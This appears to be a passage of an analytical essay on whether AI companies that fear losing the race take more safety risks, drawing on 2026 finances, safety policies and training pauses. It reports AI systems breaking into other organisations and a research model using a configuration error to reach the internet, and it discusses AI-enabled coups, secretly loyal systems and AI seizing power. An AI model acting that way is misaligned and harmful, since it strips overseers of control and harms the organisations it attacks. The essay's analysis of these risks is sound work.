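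A founder need not be selfish to reason this way. Suppose two companies each have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if they win, but each founder believes the other company's chance is 30 percent. A founder who cares only about preventing a catastrophe would raise his own company's risk to almost 30 percent if necessary to win. Both founders may do so, each believing he is making the world safer. Misjudging a rival's progress can have a similar effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a contestant that overestimates its rival's capability puts too much into speed and too little into safety.

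Trout thinks the industry's leaders really believe that winning would let them decide humanity's fate, but the statements he collects only partly support this. Altman has warned that the worst case is "lights out for all of us", and in 2023 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Both men clearly think the stakes are enormous, but they were talking about the technology rather than about losing to a particular competitor. Someone who fears a catastrophe that much also has a strong reason to be careful.

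### What the tests require us to know

A founder who loses honestly still has the company's remaining value, his private fortune and his standing, so the tests for second place and for reputation can be combined. Suppose a shortcut has a 20 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which he would lose everything. By the formula for the laggard, he should refuse it if honest defeat is worth more than two thirds as much to him as victory. A rich and respected founder might well value defeat that highly.

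A company leader will act on his own estimate of the danger. If he puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent instead of 10 percent, he will take the shortcut unless honest defeat is worth more than 91 percent of victory. An optimistic leader may therefore take the shortcut even when second place is valuable. Trout points out that founders tend to be unusually confident, and that the company willing to move fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk. Such a mistake becomes more likely as the number of companies grows. If five companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them will.

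Three of the inputs are especially uncertain. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a given shortcut would cause a catastrophe, since no catastrophe of this kind has happened. We do not know whether the race has an end, or whether a company that loses this year can still win later. And a founder's private view of defeat may differ from what he tells investors, regulators or his staff, because he has a reason to describe it differently to each of them. Financial records could show whether he has borrowed against his shares, but they would not show how much he would hate to see a rival win.

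### An unlawful bid for power

A coup requires means as well as a motive. Davidson and colleagues note that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. They consider future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks. Such systems could do the work of these people, and a leader could make the systems loyal to himself alone. He might also build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or limit access to the most powerful systems to a small group.

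A company that is losing the race is unlikely to have these means, because its rivals would have better systems. A leader who is well ahead is best placed to attempt a coup, but he would be seizing an opportunity rather than gambling for resurrection. The exception is a leader who might think he has one last chance to act because his advantage is about to disappear, perhaps because a rival is catching up or a government is about to take control of his company.

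Even then, the test usually favours restraint. Suppose an attempted coup has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, a 60 percent chance of costing the leader his freedom and fortune, and a 30 percent chance of coming to nothing and leaving him no worse off. He should attempt it only if his lawful alternative is worth less than about 14 percent of what success would be worth to him. Few rich founders are likely to value their lawful prospects so little, and limited liability would not protect them from prison. A leader who valued power above everything else might still try, and more capable AI could improve his chances.

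A leader who used AI to carry out a coup would also risk losing control of the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* at the website LessWrong argues that the plotters would have to rely on their AI systems and could not use other people to control them. If those systems had goals of their own, they could take power for themselves.

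## How have AI companies behaved when they feared falling behind?

AI companies that were behind in 2025 and 2026 did not clearly take more risk than those that were ahead. Some of their leaders said they would rather waste money than lose, and two companies adopted policies that let them relax their precautions in response to rivals' actions. But in the second half of 2026, both the front-runner and companies behind it slowed some of their work. We can't yet tell whether running short of money makes AI companies gamble, because no major developer appears to have been close to insolvency.

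### Was anyone running out of money?

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales during 2026 and lost far less money.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Funds available | more than $130 billion | $132 billion, plus $81 billion from its listing |
| Spending commitments | about $750 billion, for computing | nearly $900 billion in total |

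OpenAI is a private company, and many of its figures come from reporters' unnamed sources. The lower figure for its loss, in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), comes from reports of a presentation to investors. The higher one, in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026), comes from the Financial Times. Anthropic published its revenue and commitments before listing its shares in November, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but the quarterly results it includes are usually unaudited.

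Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was only $693 million. Most of the net loss came from a rise in the value of bonds that holders could convert into Anthropic shares, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

OpenAI's position is weaker. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to the Financial Times (cited in Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Unnamed sources told The Information that the company would use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (cited in CNA, 2026, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*). The forecast assumes that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027.

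That growth is in doubt. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, cites unnamed sources who put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's own outlook. In September, Axios had reported almost $70 billion, also from unnamed sources. The lower figure fits better with a quarter in which OpenAI took in $10 billion.

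If OpenAI used up $40 billion a year, $130 billion would last about three years. Its $750 billion in computing commitments is a bigger worry. Spread evenly over four years, it would come to nearly $190 billion a year, far more than the revenue OpenAI expects in 2027. The company needs rapid growth, new investors or suppliers willing to renegotiate. But investors recently valued it at $1.25 trillion, even after it cut the size of the funding round and lowered its target price. A company that can still sell shares at that valuation is not insolvent or distressed, though it could quickly become distressed if investors lost confidence.

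Anthropic has made similar promises. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) puts its fixed or minimum computing commitments at nearly $266 billion and its leases that have not yet begun at about $321 billion. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to about 50 percent in the summer, after revenue had more than doubled in each of the two previous quarters. A serious fall in demand for AI could therefore put Anthropic, the front-runner, in difficulty as well.

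SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, had agreed to a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers. Meta, which like Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon has other businesses to fall back on, was planning to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. Selling shares leaves more of any loss with shareholders than borrowing would, so Meta's plan looks more like an expensive investment than gambling for resurrection.

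### Nine decisions

The table lists decisions relevant to the prediction. Each company's position is a rough judgment, because a company can lead in users but trail in revenue or model quality. The last column shows who would lose most if the decision turned out badly.

| Date | Company and position | Decision | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI, among the leaders | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system first | The public |
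| September 2025 | Meta, behind | Preferred overspending to being late | Its shareholders |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, ahead in users but losing ground to Google | Declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT | Its shareholders, and users if it hurried |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, near the front | Narrowed its promise to pause | The public |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic, ahead by its own account | Held back its Mythos model | Its shareholders |
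| August–October 2026 | OpenAI, behind in revenue | Paused training twice and shelved a model | Its shareholders |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, behind in revenue | Released a model with dangerous hacking skills, under stronger safeguards | Owners of computer systems |
| September 2026 | Meta, behind | Said it had delayed a Muse model | Its shareholders |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, ahead in revenue | Delayed training its next model | Its shareholders |

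### Preferring waste to defeat

In September 2025, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Access podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. Meta had reason to feel behind, since its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that spring. But the company could survive losing the money, and most of the loss would fall on its shareholders, including Zuckerberg. His bet makes sense if being early is worth enough, and a company in no trouble might make it too.

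Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said in a 2024 podcast interview that Google co-founder Larry Page had "evidently" told people inside the company many times that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. Baker did not claim to have heard Page say this. If Page meant it literally, he saw no value in coming second. But Google was nowhere near bankruptcy, so he could say this without having to act on it.

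The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that Sam Altman had responded to Google's recent release of Gemini 3, a strong new model, by declaring a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff. He told employees to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and he postponed other projects, including advertising. The hurry could have left less time for safety testing, but the reported memo was about product quality. A company desperate for cash would also be unlikely to postpone advertising.

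### Safety policies that depend on rivals

An April 2025 clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, is closer to what the race models predict. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

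Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. Its conditions do limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, which must stay stronger than the rival's. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 10 and OpenAI's scored 9. If a rival released a comparable system with safeguards of 6, OpenAI could drop to 7 but not to 5. If the rival later fell to 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. The least careful developer would therefore set the limit for every company with a clause like this, unless the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI itself judges, prevented further reductions.

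OpenAI was among the leaders when it wrote the clause, so this is not an example of a lagging company taking risks. OpenAI would also have to announce that it was using the clause, and its public statements in the autumn of 2026 describe stronger safeguards instead.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. According to Semafor, its February 2026 policy removed that promise for cases where it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The argument may be correct, but the new policy commits Anthropic to pausing only when a pause is least likely to make it fall behind.

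The policy may also have described what Anthropic was already doing. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. So Anthropic began using its lead to hold Mythos back in the same month that it stopped promising to pause if it had no lead. The size of that lead is known only from Amodei's account, written months later.

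### Fear of a particular winner

There is some evidence that AI leaders dread a particular rival's victory. Court papers in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company he co-founded, include a September 2017 email to him from two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman. They wrote that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They also warned that the terms Musk was asking for would let him become a dictator himself.

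The email is good evidence of what Sutskever and Brockman feared, because they did not write it for publication, although the parties to a lawsuit choose which documents to put forward. It does not show whether the fear made anyone less careful. Sutskever and Brockman cited that fear in arguing to limit one person's control over OpenAI, which would have reduced one danger.

Amodei (2026) expresses a fear of authoritarian governments in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and giving this as one reason not to stop development altogether. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic was slowing down. A company can evidently dislike a competitor strongly and still be cautious, at least when that competitor seems to be some way behind. Amodei puts American companies up to a year ahead of Chinese ones.

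### OpenAI's pauses

The best evidence against the prediction that companies take extreme risks when they fear falling behind is that OpenAI slowed down while it was trying to catch up. In July 2026, its AI systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. It also began to rewrite its safety framework and introduced new monitoring that added about 20 percent to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

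The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it began around 20 September. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

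OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause lasted only eleven days, but shelving a model could have been expensive. OpenAI's sales stopped growing soon afterwards, though The Wall Street Journal's sources mainly blamed the disappointing reception of a later model, GPT-6.2. We do not know whether customers would have preferred the model OpenAI held back.

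OpenAI also took a risk between the two pauses. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber attacks. At this level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched the model that month with stronger safeguards, and sales rose sharply. OpenAI might have waited longer if it had cared only about safety, but it would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra as well if it had cared only about catching up.

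### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and control of its models' behaviour. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

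Critics doubted that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check the new one. Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Its newest products also came out as usual, including updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before the listing. The shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors may have approved of the delay or already known about it, and index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

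The staff transfers are harder to dismiss, because those people could have been making the next model more capable. Anthropic also gave up some revenue in August by cutting off customers who broke its rules. Grandhi reports Anthropic's estimate that these customers generated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue between January and September, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion. Anthropic had therefore earned a good deal of money from them before it acted.

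Anthropic's leaders are partly protected from disappointed investors, because seven co-founders hold shares with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and an independent body can elect most of the board. This helps them if they choose caution, but it would also make it harder for other shareholders to stop a reckless decision.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, a six-week delay can be sincere and costly and still leave most of the danger in place.

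### Restraint by leaders and laggards

Both leaders and laggards held back in 2026, but apparently for different reasons. OpenAI, which was behind in revenue, paused after its models had escaped control. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. A few weeks earlier, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model had broken into another company during a test. Anthropic also suspended some risky tests and training in the summer, after finding that its models had broken into three organisations. But it held back Mythos before those discoveries, and says its later delay did not follow an incident.

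This pattern fits a weaker version of the prediction, in which a company that is ahead can take precautions early, while one that is behind waits until something goes wrong. The evidence is thin, because the examples of early caution all come from one company, and we have only its own account of why it acted. The November delay also followed months of embarrassing incidents across the industry, which gave every developer a reason to tighten its security.

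OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed in 2026 that their systems had broken into other organisations, so the incidents do not distinguish the leading companies from those that were behind. Anthropic and Google each reported three victims, while OpenAI and Meta each reported one in their first disclosures. These counts depend partly on how hard each company looked. Anthropic found its three after reviewing 141,000 test runs, so its higher count could reflect a more thorough search rather than more careless testing.

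### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Trent suspects that Anthropic wanted to protect its position from competitors. A slowdown might well help a leader keep its lead. It could also give a laggard time to catch up if the leader had to wait. Self-interest could therefore explain why companies in very different positions supported the idea, but so could fear of an accident that would hurt all of them.

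Their willingness to act alone is more informative. Anthropic delayed its next model and OpenAI paused without waiting for their competitors. OpenAI did complain in November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. It proposed shared limits on AI capabilities that would rise as safety methods improved, so that careful companies would not lose out to careless ones. It also began publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help others track its progress. This could make a shared limit easier to check, but without such a limit it might backfire, because rivals who can see how close the race is may feel more pressure to hurry.

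OpenAI also wrote that it wanted many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". Some companies already have less reason to gamble everything on beating a competitor, because they stand to gain from its success. Under an agreement with Anthropic, SpaceX's AI arm could eventually bring in $3 billion a month by helping a competitor. Amazon builds rival models but also invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

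### Ordinary competition

Ordinary competition explains much of this behaviour more simply than fear of decisive defeat does. Companies in every industry spend heavily to enter a new market and hurry when a competitor launches a better product. A decision counts as gambling only if the company would have refused the same risk had it been ahead, and we rarely know whether it would have. OpenAI wrote its clause about rivals while it was among the leaders, and Anthropic narrowed its promise shortly before its sales took off, so neither decision is a clear sign of desperation.

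A company that fell behind in 2026 could have become more cautious for reasons unrelated to its position, because AI systems became much better at breaking into computers that year, which gave all developers more reason to be careful than in 2025. Comparing leading and trailing companies at the same moment would avoid this problem, but there are only about half a dozen major developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for seven of the nine decisions in the table.

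Published decisions are also a biased sample. A company has good reason to announce that it postponed a model for safety reasons, since it can expect praise, but it will probably keep quiet about shortening a test to save two weeks. Google's models broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The record probably makes AI companies look more careful than they were, and a company that had fallen behind and was quietly cutting safety work might not appear in it at all.
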